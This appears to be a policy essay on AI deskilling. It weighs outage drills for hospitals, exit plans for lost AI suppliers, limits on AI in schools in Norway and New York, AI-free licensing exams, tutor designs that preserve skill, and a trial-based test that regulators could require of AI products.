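American hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, must hold exercises at least twice a year to test their emergency plans. Regulators could require that one of these exercises simulate an AI outage every year or two, which would add little cost because hospitals already have to hold them.

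Drills would do little to maintain skill by themselves. Park and colleagues also simulated an AI that fails at random, which forces everyone to work alone for a while. Final skill was 0.127 when the AI never failed and 0.346 when it was unavailable 25% of the time. They conclude that failures strengthen skill, and they recommend "fire drills". But two drill days in a working year of 250 days take up less than 1% of the time, and in the simulation even a 5% failure rate raised final skill only to 0.16. Drills are useful mainly for finding out what has already gone wrong.

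Surprise makes a drill more realistic. The Inspector General's audit describes a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced abnormal events, both scripted, as is common in airline training, and less predictable. The study concluded that what pilots learn from scripted events may not carry over well to real flights. If a hospital tells its staff a month ahead that the software will be turned off, its managers can book fewer patients and call in the few doctors who remember how to work without it. They then won't find out whether the hospital could cope with an unexpected outage.

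Switching off the AI without warning anyone could harm patients, however. To reduce the risk, an inspector could choose the day, tell only one senior doctor, and switch off the AI in a single room. That doctor could turn it back on immediately. Once staff had coped in single rooms, the hospital could extend the drill to a whole department.

The most useful record is of how much work the department completed safely and what it postponed. If a department that normally examines 20 patients a day managed 12 during the drill, its fallback plan should assume 12. If the department reports only that the drill "was successful", an inspector has nothing to check. A hospital should be able to count a real outage as a drill if it kept the same records.

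### Fallback plans and withdrawn access

A supplier can also deliberately withdraw an AI service with little warning. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models that it sold to Windsurf, a maker of programming software. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Its users lost convenience and a tool that many preferred, but they could still choose other companies' models or connect to Claude through their own accounts.

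Italy had a broader interruption in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. People also turned to tools to get around internet blocks. In later work with more programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky instead found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less of their routine work.

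Both cases are evidence that access to AI can disappear quickly. They are weaker evidence of what would happen to people who had lost the underlying skill, because neither shows a workforce that could not work without AI. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy lost access to it, so few people could have forgotten how to program. A similar interruption after ten years of dependence could be far worse, or users might still switch to another product.

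Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to prepare for the loss of a technology supplier. If a firm buys a technology service that supports a critical function, it must have an exit plan that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming the service its clients receive. It must document the plan, test it, and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts for financial supervisors, who check compliance.

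A bank that relied on an outside AI service to detect fraudulent payments would normally have to prepare an exit plan in case it lost the service. It could meet this duty by arranging for a second AI company to take over, which would prevent vendor lock-in but not AI lock-in. If an attack or a serious flaw affected both services at once, the bank would still need people who could decide which payments to stop.

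A rule aimed at AI lock-in could copy DORA's duties to document and test the plan, and add a scenario in which no comparable AI is available. The organisation would state how much work it could still do, for how long, and who would do it. It would not need to match its normal output. A bank might check only large payments by hand and delay the rest, while a hospital might continue only urgent examinations.

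The number of staff needed follows from that minimum. Suppose a large hospital must be able to perform six urgent colonoscopies every day of the year, and each doctor can do three a day without AI software, alongside other duties. The hospital needs two doctors a day, or 730 doctor-days a year. If each doctor works 220 days a year, it needs at least four doctors who can work without the software, plus a margin for illness and resignations.

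Requiring only some doctors to keep practising unaided would also harm fewer patients. If one in five doctors had to do a fifth of their examinations unaided, the hospital in the earlier example would do 40 unaided examinations a year instead of 200, and about two patients instead of ten would miss out on having a growth found. The hospital would still have doctors who could work without the software, but this wouldn't keep the other doctors able to catch its mistakes. The others would still need tests and, if they did badly, practice on recordings or simulators.

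Nuclear power gives a stricter precedent for staffing than finance does. American rules set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift at a nuclear power station. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to full duty. An inspector can check this from the rosters. But the rules count time in the control room, so a version for AI would also have to count hours worked without AI.

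Small organisations may be unable to keep enough staff in practice at working without AI. A rural hospital with two endoscopists could instead arrange to send urgent patients to a larger hospital if its software failed. The regulator would have to review these agreements together, because five small hospitals might all be relying on the same four doctors. If the larger hospital used the same software, it would lose it at the same time, and those doctors would be busy with their own patients.

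## What could be required of schools and licensing bodies?

A hospital can keep its doctors able to work without AI only if they have already learned how, which depends largely on schools and licensing bodies. The strongest case is for testing people without AI before giving them a credential that certifies their own ability. Keeping AI out of most primary-school work is also reasonable, but Norway and New York City adopted such policies only in 2026 and have no results yet. The case for making junior professionals spend long periods working without AI is weaker, because in some jobs they may learn better with it.

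### Why first learning needs different rules

Unlike experienced staff, beginners have no earlier skill to recover, and they find it hard to notice an AI's mistakes. Judy Robertson, a professor of digital learning at the University of Edinburgh quoted in Tes, thinks AI makes so many mistakes that relying on it would be dangerous when children first meet a critical concept. More accurate AI would weaken this argument, but a child who gets an answer from AI would still not have practised working it out.

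Working without AI risks less harm at school than in a hospital. A doctor working without polyp-detecting software may miss a growth, but nobody is worse off when a nine-year-old does long division without AI, because nobody needs the answer. Schools can therefore demand a lot of unaided work. The risk rises as learners get closer to a real job, since clients need the drafts that a trainee lawyer writes.

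### Learning the skill before using the tool

The Brookings essay of July 2026 applies this idea from primary school to the first years of a career. AI would be largely absent from reading, writing, basic mathematics and basic reasoning in the early grades. High-school students could use it under supervision once they had shown they could do the work alone. Universities cannot realistically ban AI, so they would test students without it wherever a credential's value depends on the holder's own ability. Firms would then give junior staff structured phases of work without AI.

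Brookings gives three reasons for being stricter with AI than with calculators, and each suggests a practical rule. AI can be confidently wrong, so students should be able to recognise a bad answer before they use it. AI also supplies the method for solving a problem, so exams should make students choose the method themselves. And AI can write a whole essay for them, which is very tempting, so students have to do some of their writing in front of a teacher.

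The essay is a commentary and reports no trial of these proposals. The school mathematics trial described earlier gives some support for restricting ordinary chatbots, but its subjects were in high school. For younger children, the case rests mainly on how much other learning depends on reading and arithmetic, and on how little children lose by practising them unaided.

### Norway and New York City

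Norway's government announced its policy on 19 June 2026, and New York City's on 2 September.

| | Norway | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no AI use by pupils | Ages 6 to 13 | Up to eighth grade, about age 14 |
| Supervised use | Ages 14 to 16 | Five pilots and some career courses in high school |
| Learning to use AI | Ages 17 to 19 | Two 45-minute lessons for every high-school student |
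| Exceptions | Pupils who need AI-based tools | Mainly students with disabilities and those learning English |
| Form | National recommendations | One-year policy of the school system |

The Straits Times' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in primary school* gives the Norwegian age bands, but its headline makes the policy sound stricter than it is. The government asked its education directorate to issue recommendations, according to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*. These are firmer than the directorate's earlier advice in Utdanningsdirektoratet's *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI* (2024), where it told school owners to consider for themselves whether offering AI was appropriate. Norway also changed its curricula, which since 1 August 2026 have called for especially cautious use of digital devices in grades 1 to 4, as Utdanningsdirektoratet told schools. That change applies to devices in general,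 not specifically to AI.

The education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, wrote that pupils should learn to read, write and do arithmetic before they start using AI. *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen* (Elster, 2026) also quotes her view that the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-control to use it well. Her argument is about failure to acquire a skill, although she did not use that term.

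The prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, also linked the policy to falling school results, which is less convincing. The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools* reports that he pointed to a decline since about 2015, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI cannot have started it. Restricting AI might stop it from making results worse, but would not undo damage from other causes.

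Unlike the Brookings proposal, Norway's recommendations base permission to use AI on age rather than on what pupils can do. Digi.no reports that one in four Norwegian pupils reads below the level that the OECD, which runs the PISA tests, considers the minimum for further study and work. A 14-year-old who reads below that level would still be allowed to start using AI at the same time as everyone else. A school could instead let pupils use AI for a type of task once they had done it adequately on their own, though teachers would then have to manage classes in which only some pupils could use it.

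Teachers need training before they can supervise AI use. UNN's *In Norway, the government has restricted the use of AI* says that pupils in grades 8 to 10 may use AI only under teachers with appropriate training. Brookings considers teacher training the main constraint on its plan for schools. If a country allows supervised use at 14 but doesn't train its teachers, pupils may end up using AI unsupervised.

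New York's policy is stricter and more detailed. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) says that the moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's enrolment. The pilots may include at most 50,000 high-school students, in no more than five classes per school. The approved programs include Quill, which helps students read closely and support claims with evidence, and Edia, which coaches them through mathematics step by step. Students may use Quill for 15 minutes a week and Edia for 20. One reason for the limits, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, is that generative AI can make it easier for students to skip thinking they need to do themselves.

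An advisory coalition will report in April 2027, but it will probably learn little about how AI affects students' skills. Every class up to eighth grade is under the moratorium, so the city has no comparable pupils who kept using AI. High schools apply to join the pilots, and those that apply may have keener teachers than those that don't. A student who uses Quill for 15 minutes a week from September to April will use it for about seven hours in total, hardly enough to show whether it helps or harms. If the city chose at random among the schools that applied, and gave students at all of them the same test without AI before and after the pilot, it would at least have a fair comparison.

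Norway has a partial starting point for an evaluation. *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* (Marti, Rønning and Johansen, 2026), a study for the education directorate, examined head teachers' experience with AI just before the new recommendations took effect. Its interviews can show how schools used AI, but not how well pupils worked without it.

Los Angeles has also adopted a moratorium (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, 2026), so the two largest American districts now restrict student use. Other governments have taken the opposite approach. Denmark published recommendations in 2025 to encourage the use of generative AI in primary and lower secondary teaching (Eurydice, *Denmark*, 2025). German education ministers have called a ban "unrealistic and untenable", and the United Arab Emirates has made AI a required subject from kindergarten. None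 of these governments yet has results showing that its approach is better.

### Supervised exams for accountants

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body based in Britain, has more than 500,000 students, according to The Accountant. ACCA began offering remote exams during the Covid pandemic. It now has concerns about their security, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. Since March 2026 it has held its scheduled exams in test centres, except in countries where it has none. It also makes exceptions for medical needs, according to Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026).

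According to Starling Insights, one student said a friend had cheated by photographing the questions and giving them to a chatbot. ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, accepted that people also cheat in person but considered remote exams too difficult to police. ACCA made the change to stop cheating and did not cite lost skills as a reason, but the change still means that most candidates must show what they can do without AI.

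Some other professions never moved their entry exams online. American medical students sit the written parts of their licensing exam in supervised test centres. They would have to pass these exams even in the case Brookings warns of, where a student writes all their clinical reasoning with AI and then gets a licence based on those reports. The danger is greater where coursework decides the result. UC Berkeley's law school chose to ban AI from nearly all graded work from summer 2026 but still allow it for research.

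The larger gap comes after people qualify. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialist doctors, lets them keep their certification by answering about 30 questions a quarter on their own computers, and they may look things up. This is convenient and probably keeps their knowledge current, but it does not test what they can do unaided, so a doctor could keep passing after losing that ability.

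### A licensing rule for colonoscopy

The table gives an example of what a licensing body could require of a doctor who wants to perform colonoscopies without supervision. The right details would depend on evidence that nobody has yet collected.

| Ability | First test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising polyps | New recordings without the software's marks | Every three years |
| Steering the camera and looking behind folds | Supervised examinations in which the doctor searches each part of the bowel before the software does | After a long break from practice |
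| Deciding which polyps to remove | Recorded cases without AI advice | Every three years |
| Catching the software's mistakes | Recordings with the software on and errors planted in its output | Every three years |
| Writing the report | None without AI | None |

Doctors would take the first tests at the end of training. Trainees could use the software before then, since the aim is to find out whether they have learned the skill, however they learned it. The licensing body would not test unaided report writing, because doctors can write a plain report by hand during an outage, and a plain report is enough.

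How often to retest people depends on how fast their skills decline. Suppose a doctor finds 90% of the polyps in the recordings when first licensed and loses three percentage points a year, and the safe minimum is 80%. The doctor will fall below the minimum after about three years and four months. A test every five years could miss this for 20 months, while a test every three years would catch the decline at 81%, in time to arrange practice. If the doctor lost only one point a year, a test every ten years would be enough. The Norwegian study found no significant decline, so a licensing body should begin with a sample of doctors and extend the test to everyone only if enough of them fail.

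Testing everyone can be very poor value when almost everyone passes. American medical students once had to take a one-day clinical exam with actors playing patients. In 2013 the doctors Elmer Philip Lehman and Jason Guercio estimated that students together paid over $1 million for each student the exam identified as failing repeatedly. The organisers abandoned it in 2021.

Suppose a doctor is tested and finds 90% of the polyps with AI software but only 70% without it. For a trainee, the simplest answer is more training before a full licence. For a doctor who has practised for years, the licensing body could issue a licence restricted to work with the software on, and allow a year for retraining and another test. During that year, the doctor would not be allowed to teach trainees to work unaided or be one of the staff the hospital relies on in an outage.

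Britain restricts driving licences in a similar way. Someone who passes the driving test in an automatic car may drive only automatics, while someone who passes in a manual may drive both. That restriction works well because a person driving an automatic won't suddenly have to change gear by hand. But software can fail in the middle of a procedure, so a doctor with a restricted licence should work only where a fully licensed colleague can take over.

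Restricted licences could also become the norm. If they were cheaper to obtain and hospitals hired people who held them, fewer doctors would get the full licence, leading to the loss the licensing body meant to prevent. Time limits on restricted licences and a minimum number of fully licensed doctors per hospital would help.

### Working without AI in the first years of a career

Brookings criticises firms that let junior staff use AI throughout their training and judge them on their output instead of their development. It wants employers to set aside phases without AI, even if this lowers productivity. The loss of output could be considerable. Suppose a junior auditor completes ten files a week with AI and six without it. Over six months without AI, the auditor would complete about 100 fewer files, which is ten weeks' work with AI.

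A firm that accepted this cost could lose clients to cheaper competitors. A licensing body could remove that disadvantage by requiring every firm's trainees to complete a set number of cases without AI before they qualify. Brookings also suggests using the government's power as a customer. A ministry that hires auditors or lawyers could choose only firms that protect such training, though it would have trouble checking whether the trainees had worked without AI.

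A fixed phase without AI may be the wrong way to teach some skills. The small study of trainee endoscopists described earlier suggests that banning polyp-detecting software in their first year might have made them worse doctors. If an examiner can test a skill well, the licensing body should test it and let employers decide how to teach it. Phases without AI are better suited to skills that are hard to test, such as an auditor's sense of when a client's explanation is implausible.

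### Would people who pass without AI work well with it?

An accountant who does well in an exam without AI may be poor at using AI at work. The board game experiment suggests that an employer who relied only on such exams could reject some of the people who would work best with AI.

A licence certifies that someone is safe to practise, which is a narrower purpose than that of a hiring decision. An exam without AI can establish a minimum level of competence, and a separate exam with AI can test whether the candidate uses it well and notices its errors. Candidates should have to pass both. If examiners averaged the scores, a candidate who scored 90% with AI and 40% without it would get 65% and might pass.

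### Homework, disability and falling behind

A classroom rule does little about what children do at home. Bug.hr's *Norveška gotovo potpuno zabranjuje umjetnu inteligenciju u osnovnim školama* raises this objection to Norway's policy, because generative AI is available on any device with an internet connection. A school could respond by treating homework as ungraded practice and having pupils do graded work in class. If an English class meets for five hours a week, an hour of supervised writing takes up a fifth of that time, but much of the hour is useful anyway because pupils learn to write by writing. However, this approach cannot make pupils practise at home.

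Any rule against AI also needs exceptions for disability. New York must provide the technology named in a disabled student's education plan regardless of its AI policy, and it exempts other tools that such students need. An exam should allow a tool that gives a disabled candidate access to the task, but not one that does what the examiner wants to measure. A candidate who cannot type could dictate an accounting judgment to speech-recognition software, but should not have a chatbot suggest the judgment. Software that reads a text aloud is reasonable in a history exam but would defeat the purpose of a reading test.

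Students who are learning English are harder to accommodate. A newly arrived child may need a translation tool to follow a mathematics lesson, but may learn English more slowly if they always rely on it. A school could allow the tool in mathematics and gradually withdraw it in English lessons.

Pupils who are kept away from AI may also fall behind in using it, but this is not a strong objection to restrictions for young children. A child who is eight in 2026 will not start work until the mid-2030s or later, when the tools will probably be very different. The ability to judge an AI's answer should stay useful for longer than familiarity with any one product, and it depends on knowing the subject.

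The objection is much stronger for students about to leave school. New York's compulsory lessons total 90 minutes a year, which is very little time for the curriculum Brookings proposes. That curriculum covers how AI systems work and fail, their social and economic effects, and the ethical questions they raise. The head of Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed the policy in the NYC Mayor's Office announcement but recommended giving high-school students more than an hour a week with career-related AI tools. Her members have an interest in more AI in schools, but she is probably right about 17-year-olds. A student who can already write a sound essay alone loses little by learning to write one with AI, and students without AI at home may have nowhere else to learn.

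## Can AI be designed to preserve skill, and should that be funded or required?

Developers can build AI tutors that leave students more capable than an ordinary chatbot would, but hardly anyone has tested whether similar designs help experienced workers keep their skills. A government has good reason to fund research on this question and to ask for evidence of learning before it buys AI for schools. It doesn't yet know enough to require every developer to build AI this way. Requiring companies that sell AI for learning to publish the results of a standard test would be a more reasonable first step.

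Redesigning AI could help preserve skill where keeping people away from it is impractical. A city can keep chatbots out of primary classrooms, but a trainee accountant will probably use one every day. The chatbot's design affects how much of the work the trainee still does.

### How the designs are meant to work

| Method | What the AI does | Whom it mainly helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
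| Hints before answers | Suggests the next step and withholds the solution | Learners | The user asks for hints until they add up to the answer |
| The user's own attempt first | Responds only after the user has recorded an answer | Learners and experienced staff | The user types anything to unlock the answer |
| Help that fades | Does less as the user improves | Learners | The AI misjudges the user's progress |
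| Questions that prompt reflection | Asks the user to check a step or defend a choice | Learners and experienced staff | The user replies without thinking |
| Tasks handed back | Leaves some cases for a person to do alone | Experienced staff | The cases are too easy to be useful practice |
| Limits on use | Stops after a set time or number of requests | Heavy users | The user opens another chatbot |

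Chatbots rarely do any of this unless told to. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that developers have trained them to give immediate, complete answers, which leaves users with little to do except edit their requests and check the output. They propose "critical AI feedback", in which the AI sometimes asks users to think about the request or verify part of the answer. As an example, they asked DeepSeek V3.2 for a recipe. By default it wrote a long answer, but when they added a paragraph of instructions about protecting the user's thinking, it asked the user questions first.

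A developer could easily add such instructions or, with more work, reward the behaviour during training. Chalkidis and Søgaard give three toy examples and accept that researchers still have to test the effects. They also propose limits on use, and expect users to ignore suggestions to stop. Companies already cap use on free plans, so enforcing a limit is technically easy. But a limit would be based on how much people use AI rather than how much practice they lose, and China's time-limit rules have the same weakness.

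Handing tasks back to people is the method aimed most directly at deskilling. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about how AI systems should share out work, suggests that a system should "perhaps occasionally" give people tasks it would otherwise have done itself. For junior staff, the system would track what each person can do, choose tasks slightly beyond that, and gradually withdraw its templates and other help. The paper also suggests asking experts to explain their judgments or list ways a decision could go wrong. These proposals take up a few paragraphs of the paper, which is mainly about other things and reports no trial of them.

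Suppose an AI system processes 100 insurance claims a week and hands five to an employee, who spends half an hour on each. The employee gets two and a half hours of practice a week, and the AI can check the results before customers see them. An employer could arrange this without the developer's help, but software can choose the claims at random so that employees don't keep only the easy ones. It is unknown whether five claims a week would preserve the skill.

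Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that people whose main role is to correct an AI lose attention and practice. They would instead give people their own task, done independently of the AI where possible, as in a 2023 Swedish breast-screening study by Dembrower and colleagues. In that study, one radiologist and an AI system each read the scans, in place of two radiologists, and the combination found more cancers with less work.

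Buijsman and colleagues expect this to preserve the radiologist's skills, for the same reason as the second reading described earlier. But the hospital might employ fewer radiologists who could take over in an outage.

Where separate roles are impossible, as when a programmer and an AI edit the same code, they recommend regular practice without AI. They know of no studies showing whether practice designed for AI users works. They also want the AI to warn users about cases unlike its training data, which could reduce automation bias but would not give anybody more practice. Their "positive friction" (deliberate interruptions that make users reflect) is intended to stop people from unconsciously adopting an AI's values, so it isn't evidence about skill.

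### The mathematics trial in Turkey

The school trial mentioned above compared two AI designs. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of nearly a thousand high-school students in three groups. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a tutor based on the same model, and the third had only their notes and textbook. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in three grades. In each session, students practised and then took an exam without any help.

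The table shows how each AI group's average grade compared with that of the students who never had AI.

| Tool during practice | Practice grade, with the tool | Exam grade, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are percentages of the other group's grade, not percentage points. If students without AI had averaged 40 out of 100 on the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged about 33.

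Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* explains that teachers helped design the tutor, which gave hints rather than direct answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot often asked for solutions and copied them, while those with the tutor more often tried the problem themselves or asked for help with part of it.

The tutor prevented a loss but did not produce a gain. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a university's AI tutor, warns against reading the result as proof that tutors with safeguards teach more than ordinary practice. A school that saw the tutor's practice grades might well conclude that it was teaching very well. The difference appeared only on the unaided exam. Asking the students would not have revealed it, because those who had used the chatbot did not think they had learned less.

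The students took that exam immediately after losing their tool, so lower effort could explain some of the chatbot group's result. Lower effort probably does not explain all of it, because the tutor group also lost its tool and did about as well as students who never had one.

The trial cannot isolate the effect of the hints, because the tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions and common mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot had to solve the problems itself and often got them wrong. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which might reduce the harm from wrong answers or increase the harm from copying by making answers more worth copying.

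This one trial also strongly influences public debate. Atagün reports in *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* that the OECD's 2026 education outlook illustrates its warning with a Turkish field study of around 1,000 students, which is apparently the same trial. The warning is therefore not fully independent evidence.

### Results from other trials

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identified six experiments in which researchers gave everyone the same AI but steered some people towards using it for learning. The gains below are in standard deviations, relative to people who had the AI without steering.

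| How researchers steered people | Gain in later test scores |
|---|---|
| A tutor that withholds answers (the Turkish trial) | 0.18 |
| Written guidance, first experiment | 0.22 |
| A structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 |
| A requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 |
| A tutor that guides students step by step | No clear gain |
| Written guidance, second experiment | None |

Four successes out of six are encouraging, but they were measured against worse uses of AI, not against learning without AI. The gain of 0.18 in Turkey only brought students back to about the level of those who had no AI.

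Ordinary AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account already open. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later the gap was about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

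Students with AI were also more likely to cheat on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the first gap. Nobody cheated in the second session.

Most students who used AI in this experiment asked it to explain things. Those who had it do the work submitted much better essays but lost that advantage when they wrote alone a week later. Probably fewer than ten students did this, so the comparison is weak. The main result matters more for policy because it shows that an AI without special safeguards need not reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies, some of which tested specially designed tools, and found that AI raised learning by 0.19 standard deviations on average.

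The students also had a reason to learn because their pay depended on their performance. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, where pay was fixed, most people with an assistant reported using it mainly to get answers. The studies differ in many other ways, but they suggest that what people are rewarded for may matter as much as limiting the help the AI gives.

Several tests of tutors had good results without settling which feature helps:

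- In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against about 2% for those with no help. The help included worked solutions, so withholding answers is not always necessary.
- *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, Google's AI for teaching, in British classrooms. The researchers put the probability that it prepared pupils for new problems better than human tutors alone at 93.6%. But human tutors supervised every session and could change what the AI wrote, so the result does not apply to a pupil alone with a chatbot.
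- *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers many different tools. Some classes had a coach that withheld final answers, while others had an assistant that explained concepts and homework questions on request. An average gain across such a mixture does not show that withholding answers caused it.

Researchers have also tried structuring how students use AI, without changing the AI itself. In *From tool to scaffold*, students learning English in Saudi Arabia logged their use of AI and followed set routines to check its output. They reported only moderate reliance on it, though self-reports don't show how well students write without AI. According to the study, students who are poor at judging information may benefit less. If so, giving every pupil in a school the same tool could help the strongest pupils most.

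Almost all this research is about people learning something new over weeks or less. Contractor and Reyes mention one study of professionals, by Autor and colleagues, in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without AI, but not the work of junior ones.

### How people get round the friction

Users can defeat a design without breaking any rule, and a design can change how people appear to use a tool without changing what they learn. In the second guidance experiment in the table, by Franco and colleagues, written advice made students paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores.

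Students more commonly get around such designs by opening another chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) studied millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform in the years after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. The study compared problems that a chatbot could easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It did not assign anyone to use AI, so its conclusion depends on nothing else having changed those differences. If the conclusion is right, outside chatbots can make a platform less useful for practice even when its owner changes nothing.

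Suppose a tutor raises unaided scores by 0.2 standard deviations among pupils who use it, but its refusals drive 40% of the class to an ordinary chatbot that lowers their scores by 0.2. The class gains only 0.04 on average. A laboratory trial in which pupils could not open another chatbot would show a gain five times as large.

Supervision would prevent some of this, but it is expensive. Making the tutor less annoying may be cheaper. The tutor could give the full solution after two serious attempts and then set a similar problem, so that a stuck pupil has less reason to leave.

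### What research grants should pay for

Grants suit the many questions that developers have little reason to answer. A company that pays for a trial bears the cost, while its competitors can copy a successful design for free. If the trial shows that its product harms users, the company may prefer not to publish. A public grant could require the researchers to register the trial beforehand, publish whatever they find and release the AI tutor's instructions.

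One useful trial would separately test the Turkish tutor's two features, hints and correct solutions. Researchers could divide 800 students into four groups of 200 and give each group an AI with hints, correct solutions, both, or neither. The trial could then estimate the effect of each feature by comparing the 400 students whose AI had it with the 400 whose AI did not.

The larger gap is in research on experienced workers. A grant could pay radiology departments to use software that shows its marks only after the radiologist has made their own reading. Researchers would compare these departments with others where the marks appear at once, testing radiologists without the software every six months. They would also have to record missed cancers and reading times, because a design could preserve skill but make patients worse off.

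Such a study would take years, but long studies of AI and skill are possible. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed learners through years of practice in which they could hand problems to AI, then tested how well they performed without it.

### What a school system could demand when it buys AI

Brookings proposes that governments buying AI for schools, universities and training institutions specify that it guide students rather than answer for them. Governments would judge the AI on how users develop rather than on whether they like it. Brookings argues that companies will not supply enough AI of this kind on their own, because instant answers are more profitable than making people struggle.

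Some companies already offer AI tools designed to support learning. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025 that asks guiding questions, and other developers have similar modes. But students can usually leave these modes with one click, and companies have little reason to prevent that. A school system can ask for a version that only the teacher can turn off.

"Productive struggle", which Brookings wants the software to enforce, is too vague to put in a contract. A supplier could satisfy it by making the product slow. The buyer would do better to specify things it can check:

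- The tutor's restrictions are on by default, and teachers can change them for a class or a pupil.
- Teachers can see how often pupils tried a problem before asking for help.
- The supplier lets independent researchers compare classes that have the product with classes that do not.
- The school system can end the contract if pupils with the product do worse without AI than pupils who never had it.

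The last condition requires a test, but a large buyer can afford one. A school system that spent $10 a year on each of 100,000 pupils would have a budget of $1 million, and could spend $50,000 of it on an annual comparison. Small districts could share the cost or rely on a larger district's results.

A mistaken procurement requirement is also easier to correct than a mistaken law, because the buyer can change it at the next contract renewal. Until then, it affects only the school system. But a contract covers only the product the school buys, so it does not apply to the ordinary chatbots pupils use at home.

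Public hospitals could buy in the same way, but they should be slower to demand restrictions. Diagnostic software that withholds an answer could harm a patient, which is a more serious risk than a tutor slowing a pupil down. For now, a hospital could ask for software that can wait for the doctor's own judgment before showing its answer, and decide later when to use that feature.

### A test that a regulator could run

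A law can require developers to preserve users' skills only if an inspector can tell whether they have done so. The test should measure what people can do after using the product. Counting hints or refusals is not enough, because a product can have many of both and teach nothing.

A regulator could run it as follows:

1. Choose the task and the kind of user, for example adults learning bookkeeping, and test everyone without AI.
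2. Assign people at random to use the product as sold or to study for the same time without AI.
3. Let them work for several weeks.
4. Take the product away and wait at least two days, so that impatience at losing it can wear off.
5. Give everyone new problems under supervision, and pay them for correct answers.
6. Compare the two groups, counting everybody originally assigned to each.

The last step matters because people who dislike the product may drop out. If a developer could exclude them, the remaining users might look more capable only because the weakest had left.

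The number of people needed depends on how small a loss the regulator wants to detect:

people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If d is 0.2, about the size that Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment, each group needs about 400 people (392 by the formula). A loss of 0.2 would move an average person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 42nd percentile. Detecting a loss half that size would take four times as many people.

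The regulator must then decide what counts as passing. One rule is that a product passes unless the trial finds a statistically significant loss, but this rewards developers for running small trials, which are unlikely to detect a loss. A better rule is that a product passes only if the trial rules out a loss of 0.2 or more. The table compares the two rules for a harmful product that lowers unaided scores by 0.2 and a harmless one that does not change them.

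| People in each group | Harmful product passes if no significant loss appears | Harmful product passes if the trial must rule out the loss | Harmless product passes if the trial must rule out the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 2.5% | 17% |
| 400 | 19% | 2.5% | 81% |
| 1,000 | Under 1% | 2.5% | 99% |

The first rule gives developers of harmful products an incentive to test as few people as possible, while the second gives developers of harmless products good reason to test more.

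A trial can be smaller if the first test predicts people's later scores well. If it explains half of the variation in those scores, about 200 people in each group are enough. A trial in schools may need to be much larger, because schools usually have to assign whole classes, and pupils in the same class tend to have similar results. If classes have 25 pupils and a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes, each group would need about 1,300 pupils.

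This makes the test practical for AI tutors and general chatbots, which have many users, but not for specialised software. The two colonoscopy studies described earlier covered only 19 doctors in Poland and 13 in Norway, and a manufacturer could hardly find 400 endoscopists for a trial of every new product. A trial lasting several weeks is also much better at detecting failure to acquire a skill than deskilling, which may take years.

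Making the test a condition of sale could also keep useful tools off the market. An accountant may be glad to use a tool that doubles their output even if their unaided bookkeeping gets slightly worse. For most skills that is a reasonable choice, and a government should not ban the tool because of it. Requiring a pass makes sense when the product is meant to build unaided ability, as a tutor is. A company that sells software to teach mathematics should be able to show that its users learn at least as much as they would from a textbook.

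### Would developers design for the test?

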